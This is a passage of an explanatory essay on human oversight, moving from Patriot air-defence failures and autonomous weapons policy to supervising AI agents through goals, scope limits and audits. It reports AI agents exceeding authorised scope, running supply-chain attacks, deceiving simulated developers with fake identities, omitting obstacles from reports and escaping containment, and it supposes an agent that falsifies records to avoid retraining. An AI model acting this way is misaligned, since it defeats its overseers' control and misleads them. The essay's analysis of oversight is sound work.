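The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, published its findings in January 2005. It found that the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles and almost certainly destroyed all of them, so the automation worked well for its main purpose. The board named three shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, the air-defence units shared too little information about what was in the sky, and the Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software.

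That way of operating suited the heavy missile attack for which the Army had prepared. In Iraq the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged. If the computers had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, they would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Many sorties never came near a battery, so the real exposure was lower. Still, the same software's warnings became less trustworthy when most of the aircraft overhead were friendly.

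John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot for much of his career and studied the human side of the failures at the Army's request. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he traces them to choices made long before the invasion. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what operators would need to overrule the machine. Tests had revealed classification errors, but the Army neither fixed them fully nor taught crews to recognise them. Crews practised set drills, which prepared them poorly for deciding when the computer was wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

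The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training, and improving identification and data links. The Army changed software and procedures and revised some of its training. Keeping experienced people in a post where almost nothing happens is harder than installing a display, and Hawley, writing fourteen years after the shootdowns, still did not think the Army gave its crews the expertise the supervisory job requires.

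### Control before and after the shot

A crew with less than a minute can exercise only limited judgment, and many who know military practice think critics of autonomous weapons look for control in the wrong place. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces exercise control through the whole targeting process. In NATO's version, commanders set the aims, staff find and vet targets, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians, a commander approves the strikes, a crew carries them out, and analysts assess the results. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto a planned target may never see it, and relies on coordinates that other people checked hours or days before. Air forces gave up control long ago if control requires the person at the trigger to understand and judge the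 target.

Horowitz takes the argument further with a hypothetical missile for air combat. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then looks for an enemy aircraft with its own image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He considers this compatible with human judgement because accountable people decided to use force and chose the weapon, as they do with today's radar-guided missiles. He also explains that the US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners want, because in its view the phrase implies closer supervision than many existing weapons receive.

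Ekelhof and Horowitz are right about how armed forces work. But the bomber pilot's colleagues vetted the particular building he hit, whereas the people behind Horowitz's missile vet only a kind of target and leave the missile to classify the object ahead. The Patriot failed at this step. Horowitz accepts that the difficulty of the step matters. As a rule of thumb, he finds it easier to imagine autonomous weapons working in "cleaner" surroundings, so he expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight than a weapon against ships or planes.

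Setting criteria in advance, rather than judging each case, also loses what a person can notice on the spot. In September 2026 the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the hearing opened with an example from Kirkuk in 2004. An American squad leader came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A planner writing criteria in advance would reasonably have listed a machine gun firing from a car as hostile.

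The witnesses complained mainly about speed. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", and gave Ukraine as an example of AI compressing decisions from hours to minutes. This objection applies to Ekelhof's account as much as to the single approver, because vetting takes time too. Twenty analysts who each work ten hours a day can give each of 50 targets four hours of analyst time. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have only twelve minutes for each, even if every stage of the process still exists on paper.

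Ukraine's drones have also changed how people supervise individual weapons. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot during the final approach, so Ukrainian developers have added software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and flies the remaining distance alone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Her estimate comes from wartime practice rather than a controlled trial, and it doesn't measure whether the pilots picked the right targets. The pilot still approves the target but can't call off the attack once the link is lost, which is the reverse of the Phalanx operator's position. A force under heavy jamming will want such drones, and probably also ones that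 find targets themselves.

If armed forces exercise control mostly before and after a weapon is fired, they have to protect the planning and the review. The recent American record is not encouraging. On the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, in February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood next to a naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. US military investigators said that American forces had probably carried out the strike. By mid-September the Pentagon had not released its findings, and nobody outside the Pentagon knew whether AI had helped to pick the target, so the case is not evidence against AI. But if an out-of-date target file was the cause, no one launching the missile could have caught the error.

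Review has weakened too. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, its data platform had lost funding, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another witness, asked how far the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US watchdog's survey that October, which raised similar doubts about monitoring. If a military defends autonomous weapons by pointing to the whole process, it has to maintain review, the last stage of that process.

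Directive 3000.09 does not close this gap, because it applies only to weapons. Software that ranks targets for a person to approve can fall outside it, even if the person approves nearly everything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover the software, where much of the deciding now happens.

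### Where the rules stand

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), aims to speed up AI adoption but also calls for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Either a human on the loop or higher-level oversight could meet this definition.

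It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still urging changes to the definitions in late July. On 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 text as the department's policy. The law gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of any change, but the notice need not be public.

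In April 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text contrasts today's practice, in which a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. When asked about this, a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may accurately describe current practice, but the 2023 directive does not require it.

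The Pentagon is also preparing to field far more of these weapons. It plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, with initial operations due by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Patriot errors in 2003 happened without any enemy trying to cause them. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that foreign adversaries would manipulate such weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian harm.

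Who may set the limits is also in dispute. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Only the chain of command would then have the authority to stop such a system. This protects soldiers from a supplier who switches off their equipment during battle, but it also removes an outside party that might object.

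International rules are further off. States that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

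The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had supported in a UN committee the month before. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that shoots at missiles would probably be restricted rather than banned, and the Red Cross and the Pentagon disagree less about such guns than the treaty dispute suggests. But the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block a binding text in 2028 as they could in 2026.

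### What does not carry over to AI agents

If a company cites air defence as proof that people can supervise an AI agent doing its work without approving each action, it is relying on conditions that it probably does not have.

A Phalanx has a single task, and its crew can define a target in numbers. The retailer's agent has to settle complaints fairly under a returns policy, which means interpreting letters from customers whose problems nobody listed in advance. Even for the Patriot, with its short list of threats, the people who wrote the criteria defined one category too broadly, and a jet matched it. Such errors will happen more often as the work becomes more varied.

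The gun's reach is a few kilometres, and its crew turns the automatic mode on for an attack and off again afterwards. The US directive makes such limits of time and place a condition of using the weapon. An agent may run all day and act on computers that belong to other companies. (The directive does not apply at all to autonomous cyber capabilities, which are the military systems most like a software agent.)

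Air-defence crews lack time more than ability. With ten quiet minutes and a working data link, the operators in Kuwait could have identified the object as a Tornado. Their experience is therefore of little help in overseeing a system whose work the overseers could not judge even with plenty of time.

Although it misclassified an aircraft, a Patriot has no representation of its operators and no goal that their veto would frustrate. If a crew orders it to hold fire, the order fails only through a fault, a wrong setting or lack of time. A capable agent that plans towards a goal might treat an interruption as an obstacle. Designers of air-defence systems have never had to guard against that, so their decades of experience are no evidence that a stop order would work on such an agent.

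The retailer's manager can suspend the agent often, and on far weaker evidence than a Phalanx operator would need, because a mistaken suspension makes some customers wait an extra hour for their refunds. This holds only if he designs the work so that a pause does little harm.

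## Setting objectives and limits in advance

Before the agent starts, the retailer's manager has to put into words how he would judge an afternoon's complaints, whereas a gun crew can set its criteria in numbers. His instruction needs a goal, which states what the work is for, and constraints, which rule out particular results or methods even if they would be useful. It also needs a scope, which lists the accounts, tools and records the agent may use, and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask.

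His note that morning set a goal and two constraints, the £100 cap and the ban on touching bank details. It did not define the agent's scope, so it was unclear whether the agent was allowed to log in to the courier's website to redirect a parcel, or offer a customer a discount for withdrawing a bad review. It also set no conditions under which the agent should come back to him, not even if a customer wrote that the product had injured her child.

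A manager can limit an agent with a constraint, which lists the actions it may not take and allows all others, or with a scope, which lists the only actions it may take. Because the manager cannot list every harmful action, a scope protects better against those he didn't foresee, but it also stops the agent from taking harmless steps he forgot to allow.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing such instructions as a specification that software can enforce. The specification lists the agents, tools and data sources, the checkpoints where work pauses for a person's permission or clarification, and the limits on what the whole application may do, called its "behavioral envelope". Their prototype demonstrates some of the core mechanisms. This approach suits limits such as the £100 cap much better than goals such as fair treatment.

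### Mission command

Armies have long delegated in this way. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and mostly leaves them to decide how. The practice goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, expected plans to break down once fighting began and wanted officers who could act sensibly when that happened.

Suppose a brigade commander orders a captain to seize a bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross the river. She arrives to find the bridge destroyed. Because she knows the purpose, she looks for a ford. If the only ford lies in another unit's sector, she radios before going there, since the order set boundaries between units. Before she left, she had also given a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains her plan so that the commander can catch a misunderstanding. (The plans that Claude Code presents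 to its users serve a similar purpose, and users reject 39 percent of them.)

She also doesn't disguise her soldiers as medics to get them across, although nothing in the order covered it. The order leaves out much of what keeps her conduct acceptable. The US Army's doctrine on mission command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), lists seven principles. Two of them, commander's intent and mission orders, concern what the commander communicates. Three others, competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, have to exist before he writes the order.

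Armies build these slowly. The captain and her commander went through similar schools and exercises, and learned the same law of war. He has seen her work and can give her more freedom than he gives a newcomer. She knows what he would object to, and she could face a court martial if she went badly wrong. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) studies how the American, British and Israeli armies tried to adopt the Prussian practice, and describes a persistent gap between their written doctrine and how they commanded.

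A language model has been trained on far more text about law and customer service than any captain has read, and it could probably explain why soldiers must not pose as medics. The main problem with giving it a written objective is that the manager has little basis for predicting whether it will act on that knowledge when it handles the fifteen-hundredth complaint. He does not have years of experience working with it, it does not face court-martial as a soldier does, and the vendor may replace it in a few months.

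### Why stated goals miss intended ones

Suppose a manager wants customers treated fairly, but his software counts closed complaints. If he tells an AI agent to close as many as possible, it can send each customer a polite letter and mark the complaint resolved. OpenAI described a simple case of this problem in 2016. Its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race.

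Better search widens this kind of gap, and a simple statistical model shows why. Suppose each possible way of handling the backlog has a true value and a measured score, which equals the true value plus an independent error. The true value and the error each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the option with the highest score. An option can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any high score.

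| Options compared | Average score of the winner | Its average true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Training can produce the effect even if no agent ranks a thousand plans, because it reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, and a more capable AI model can find more ways to score well.

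With these errors, the manager will overestimate how well the agent is doing, but he still gains from a better search because the true value keeps rising. A widening gap between his estimate and the true value therefore does not by itself show that stronger optimisation does harm.

An agent that searches more options can end up with a worse one if a few options have enormous errors in their scores. Suppose one option in a thousand exploits a fault in the measure, such as closing complaints unanswered, which adds ten points to its score and nothing to its true value. A set of ten options includes one like this only 1 percent of the time, so the winner's true value is still about 1.1 on average. A set of a thousand includes at least one 63 percent of the time, and it almost always wins. The winner then scores about 8 on average, but its true value averages slightly less than 1, which is lower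 than when the agent searched only ten options.

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors become rarer so slowly that they dominate the highest scores. When such error is independent of the true value, and true values have much thinner tails, harder selection eventually brings the winner's expected true value back down to that of an option picked at random. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso extended this result to the training of language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and the paper proves that this penalty does not prevent the failure when the error is heavy-tailed. However, the scoring models they tested appeared to have light tails, so the result is more a warning about future scoring systems than a description of present ones.

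True value can also fall for other reasons, such as when an extreme option lies outside the conditions in which the measure was reliable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton optimised language models against one learned score and judged the results with another, which stood in for human opinion. As optimisation continued, the second score rose to a peak and then fell.

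One remedy is to have the agent search less hard. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that picks at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary options instead of always taking the best. In the example with the faulty measure, this agent hits the fault only 1 percent of the time, and its choice is worth about 1.2 on average, more than the top-scoring option out of either ten or a thousand. But the method needs a pool of mostly safe options, and it gives up the unusual, excellent solution, which may be what the customer is paying a capable agent to find.

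### Agents that exceed their scope

An agent may also pursue the right goal by means its instructions forbid. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a simulated security exercise and limited which software it could attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside those limits, slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. Astra also created fake identities to deceive simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

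AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so the 29.2 percent figure applies to the model without its usual safeguards. No real system was at risk. The figure also does not indicate how often the retailer's agent would exceed its scope, because this was a hacking exercise and AISI says information from earlier incidents helped it find such failures.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial. This could bias the result either way, because a model might behave better when it thinks it is being tested, or might treat an attack as acceptable when it thinks nobody can be hurt. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway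 because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

AISI also tried a clearer instruction, which put anything not specifically listed out of scope. The behaviour then fell substantially, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. So part of the problem was an unclear boundary, which better drafting can fix. The prompt in an earlier AISI evaluation had a similar gap. OpenAI explains that it named systems as in or out of scope but did not say how agents could use their live internet access. AISI thinks this may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol taking two unsanctioned actions. The attacks that continued under the clearer instruction are more worrying, because the manager cannot prevent them by writing better instructions.

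OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results can be accurate if the models respond differently to different situations. A company may train away the failures it knows about without making a model respect limits in general. OpenAI acknowledges in a note added on 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, so customers should not assume that the 0 percent will hold in their own.

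The problem also occurs outside OpenAI. In October, AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during an AISI evaluation.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model tended to exceed what users had authorised without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The decision is evidence that a developer can measure this failure and hold back a product because of it, since OpenAI has more reason to exaggerate its models' reliability than to invent a fault that stops a launch.

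Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a job is done. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Deliberate limits and ordinary faults can both block an agent from its goal. If training rewards finished tasks and the graders miss some of the ways agents get around limits, training will reward some of those workarounds too. AISI likewise attributed unsanctioned behaviour in its testing to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective, according to IT Brief UK.

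Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI may therefore have undone the regression in 6.1 without improving much on the model that AISI tested in September. For the retailer, the omissions matter as much as the scope, because a manager who isn't told about an obstacle has no reason to ask how the agent got past it.

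### Specifications and constitutions

AI developers try to supply some of the shared background that officers get from their training. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions prevail in a conflict. Since 2025 the spec has required agents to work within an agreed scope of autonomy that covers which sub-goals they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when they must pause for approval. The scope must expire unless the user reconfirms it. Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It has a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on explaining the reasons behind its guidance, so that the model can apply those reasons to cases the text does not cover.

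Explaining reasons is the part most like mission command. A model that has learned why deception is wrong should not need a rule about fake accounts, just as the captain did not need one about medics. Publication also helps the overseer, who can point to a breach instead of arguing about what the developer intended.

But a document affects behaviour only through training, which relies on people or other models to score how well each answer follows the document. Those scores contain errors, so the selection problem also arises at this earlier step. The *Model Spec* was already public when OpenAI trained Astra, and the model's written reasoning often identified the scope correctly before the model exceeded it, so a longer document would have added little in those runs.

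### Agents that ask

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should not be given fixed objectives. He wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies a similar idea to written objectives. It describes an agent that treats the stated objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and acts cautiously elsewhere. In simulations, the designer wrote an objective for a world without lava. When lava appeared, an agent that took the objective literally went through it, while the cautious agent mostly went around.

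The same uncertainty gives an agent a reason to ask and, in a model called the off-switch game, to let people turn it off. Suppose the returns policy does not clearly cover a refund. Paying it is worth £20 in goodwill if the claim is honest and costs £500 if it is part of a fraud. Asking the clerk takes £2 of her time, and she always judges correctly. The agent should ask rather than pay whenever it puts the chance of fraud above 0.4 percent, because the expected loss to fraud is then more than £2. If it puts the chance at 0.1 percent when it is really 2 percent, it will pay without asking and lose an average of £10 to fraud on each such case. So the method protects the retailer only if the agent judges its own uncertainty accurately, including in cases unlike any in its training.

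Someone also has to answer when a model asks for permission. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked before attacking, which neither of the older models did, yet it also attacked more often than either of them. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The simulations reveal little about what Astra would have done after a clear refusal, but a busy company could easily send the same vague reply. The retailer can guard against this by having its own software block the action until a named person releases it, so that silence or an automatic message counts as a refusal.

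### Narrow grants

If the agent cannot reach a system, its interpretation of the instruction matters less. The first of the ten principles for agents in the Singapore consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design applies this principle through separate software that checks each interaction against the agent's permissions, so the limits do not depend on "any individual agent's self-restraint".

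Setting objectives and limits in advance deals with scope violations better than the other two responses, provided that the limits cover totals as well as single actions. With only a cap of £100 per refund, the agent could pay out £200,000 by making 2,000 refunds in an afternoon. The manager could add a daily limit of £5,000, a limit of one refund per order, and access that expires at six o'clock. The payment system can enforce all of these without interpreting anything.

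Enforcement of limits can still fail. The agents in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had escaped from a test environment meant to contain them. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models in September after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. When it resumed training, it cut off the models' internet access. AISI expects that containment may become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

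Few customers could accept a limit that severe. The retailer's agent must write to customers and read what they send, so it can mislead them using only the access its task requires. Narrowing its permissions further would remove the flexibility that makes an agent more useful than an ordinary refund form. Permissions also don't correct a badly chosen goal. The agent could close 1,500 complaints with polite, empty letters without exceeding a cap or accessing a forbidden record. The manager would find out only when customers wrote again or somebody read the closed complaints.

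## Sampling and auditing what systems did

To find those empty letters, the retailer can audit the agent's actions, their results, or the agent itself. Each kind of audit misses faults that the others can find.

### Actions, outcomes and the system itself

In an action audit, one of the manager's colleagues samples a hundred of the afternoon's 2,000 actions and checks each against the returns policy. She would probably catch a refund paid on a forged receipt, but she might approve all the empty letters, because each is courteous and none breaks a rule.

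An outcome audit measures later events, such as how many customers wrote again within a month or disputed a charge with their bank. This would expose the letters, though a month late. Outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A bad batch of kettles will bring repeat complaints however well the agent answers them. The retailer could separate the agent's effect from that of the kettles by sending a random tenth of complaints to human clerks and comparing the two groups' outcomes.

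In a system audit, testers question the agent, give it invented complaints, or study the model's training data and internal workings. They can test a situation that has not come up yet, such as the customer whose child was injured, and find a fault before it hurts anyone. The retailer can invent complaints, but usually only the vendor can examine the model's internal workings.

All three depend on evidence the agent did not write. Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if people can check success, compliance and important side effects using evidence from outside the model's account. The auditor should therefore take the amount of a refund from the payment company's records, not from the agent's daily summary. Zhu and Cai also treat the model, the software around it and the setting it works in as a single configured system, since changing the software alone can change how the agent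 behaves. If the vendor updates the model or the retailer connects a new tool, earlier audits no longer describe the system in use.

### Patrols and alarms

To save work, the retailer could wait for complaints instead of sampling. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) gave the two approaches their usual names in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which is about how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do and looks for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot violations and complain, and it acts on their complaints. Critics who saw few patrols had concluded that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that its members had good reason to prefer alarms, because they then don't have to inspect agencies that upset nobody, and other people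 do most of the looking.

Alarms are also good at finding isolated errors. If the agent fails to pay one customer the £60 it owes her, a random sample of a hundred actions has a 5 percent chance of including the mistake, but the customer will almost certainly notice.

Complaints reveal a harm only if somebody notices it, minds it and knows where to complain. A customer who receives £80 too much will probably keep quiet, and one whose address the agent gave to a stranger may never find out. The agent can also suppress complaints without anyone having planned it, for instance by offering a discount to a customer who withdraws a bad review. Complaints also come after the damage, which is acceptable for a late refund but not for a harm nobody can repair.

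Political scientists have argued for decades about how legislators can oversee officials who know more than they do. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects these officials to mislead legislators systematically, which would make delegating to them the same as abdicating, and another that assumes legislators' extensive oversight is enough. Alarms offer some help to an overseer who knows less than the system she oversees, because a customer can report that her parcel never came without following the agent's reasoning. This advantage disappears when recognising the harm takes expertise, as when an agent introduces a subtle weakness into the retailer's security software.

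The retailer should therefore focus its audits on actions that are unlikely to draw complaints, such as overpayments, access to personal data and changes to records that customers never see.

### How much a clean sample proves

If an auditor checks 100 actions chosen at random and finds nothing wrong, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent. If each action independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

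A hundred clean audits therefore put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3 percent, so some sixty actions that afternoon could still have been wrong. A single error in the sample would have raised the bound only to about 4.7 percent.

The rule also assumes that she recognises every failure she looks at. If she recognises each one with probability *d* and finds none, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). The retailer can estimate *d* by mixing doctored records into her sample. If she catches twelve fakes out of twenty, *d* is about 0.6 and the bound rises from 3 percent to 5 percent. This estimate holds only for the kinds of fault somebody thought to fake, and *d* may be far lower for faults nobody anticipated.

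The table shows how many clean audits each bound requires and how long they take, assuming five minutes per audit and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean audits if *d* = 1 | Auditors' time | Auditors' time if *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.25 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 125 years | 1,250 years |

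A single retailer rarely needs the assurance in the bottom row. At 2,000 actions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once every 500 days, and most such failures cost a refund. But a vendor with a thousand customers of this size runs two million actions a day and should expect two of these failures daily. If one in a thousand of them does serious damage, the vendor will have a serious incident about every 500 days. The retailer could not reach the bottom row even with unlimited auditors, because its agent would take 1,500 days to perform the required three million actions, and the vendor will have replaced the model long before then. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that a demonstration of a single completed task can prove feasibility but gives little evidence about rare, severe failures.

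Auditors can find more faults with the same effort by looking where faults are likely. Suppose ten of the 2,000 actions are wrong, and eight of those are among the hundred largest refunds. A random sample of a hundred has about a 40 percent chance of including any wrong action. Checking the hundred largest refunds would find eight, but auditors would learn nothing about the other 1,900 actions, and the 3/*n* bound would not apply to them. It makes sense to split the time between a targeted sample, which finds faults to fix, and a random one, which gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate.

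### Copies of one model

The rule of three also treats each audited action as independent evidence. If one of a company's hundred clerks misreads the returns policy, the mistake mostly affects only her own work, but a hundred copies of one model are likely to misread it in the same way. A copy that has misunderstood its instructions will also probably keep repeating the mistake.

Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with the design effect. If the auditor takes *m* actions from each cluster, and failures within a cluster have correlation *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the total sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent audits that would be equally informative.

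With clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. An audit of 10,000 actions then counts for about 920 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.33 percent. If all 10,000 actions came from a single cluster, they would count for about ten. (The correction is approximate, especially when failures are very rare, but it gives the right sense of scale.)

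The auditor can recover much of the lost evidence by sampling one action from each of many sessions instead of a hundred from each of a few. This works for errors that arise within a session, such as a misunderstood instruction, but not for a fault that every copy of the model shares, such as a wrong response to an unusual event that has not happened yet. When the event occurs, all the copies may fail on the same day, even after months of clean samples.

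Shared faults do have one advantage for the auditor. A fault she finds in one copy of the model is probably in all of them, unlike one clerk's misreading of the policy, so the vendor can correct every copy together.

### When inspection deters

Companies audit only a small share of their employees' expenses, and this works well enough because the audits also influence the claims that nobody checks. The economist Gary Becker explained why in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person who weighs costs and benefits will not commit an offence if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain.

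A clerk could pocket £50 through a false refund. If the retailer audits one refund in twenty and always recognises a fake, the penalty must be above £1,000 for the expected penalty to exceed £50. If auditors recognise only half of the fakes they see, the penalty must be above £2,000. Losing her job would cost the clerk more than either amount, so these audits could deter her even though they would miss at least nineteen false refunds out of twenty.

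Auditing the same sample achieves much less when an AI agent does the work. The clerk changes her behaviour because she would mind being fired, but no known penalty deters today's agents in this way, and the retailer should not assume that one exists. The vendor can retrain a model after a bad audit, but this repairs only the faults that somebody found and does not protect against faults in unaudited work.

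A future agent might pursue a goal that retraining would keep it from achieving. To avoid retraining, it would have a reason to behave well, but also to falsify the records or behave well only when an audit seemed likely. Companies face a similar risk from embezzlers, so they do not let the person who handles the cash keep the books.

Penalties also change behaviour in unwanted ways. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, Prendergast presents evidence that Los Angeles police officers responded to increased oversight by doing less crime-fighting, apparently to avoid being investigated. A vendor that retrains its agent after every wrongly paid refund could see a similar effect, even if the agent does not care about penalties, because refusing doubtful claims would also prevent wrongful payments. The auditor therefore has to count wrongful refusals as well.

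Deterrence makes more sense for the vendor than for the agent it builds. A vendor minds losing money and customers, so a contract that fines it for failures found in an audit gives it a reason to build a better agent, but also a reason to build one that does well in audits without being better otherwise.

### When the system can recognise a test

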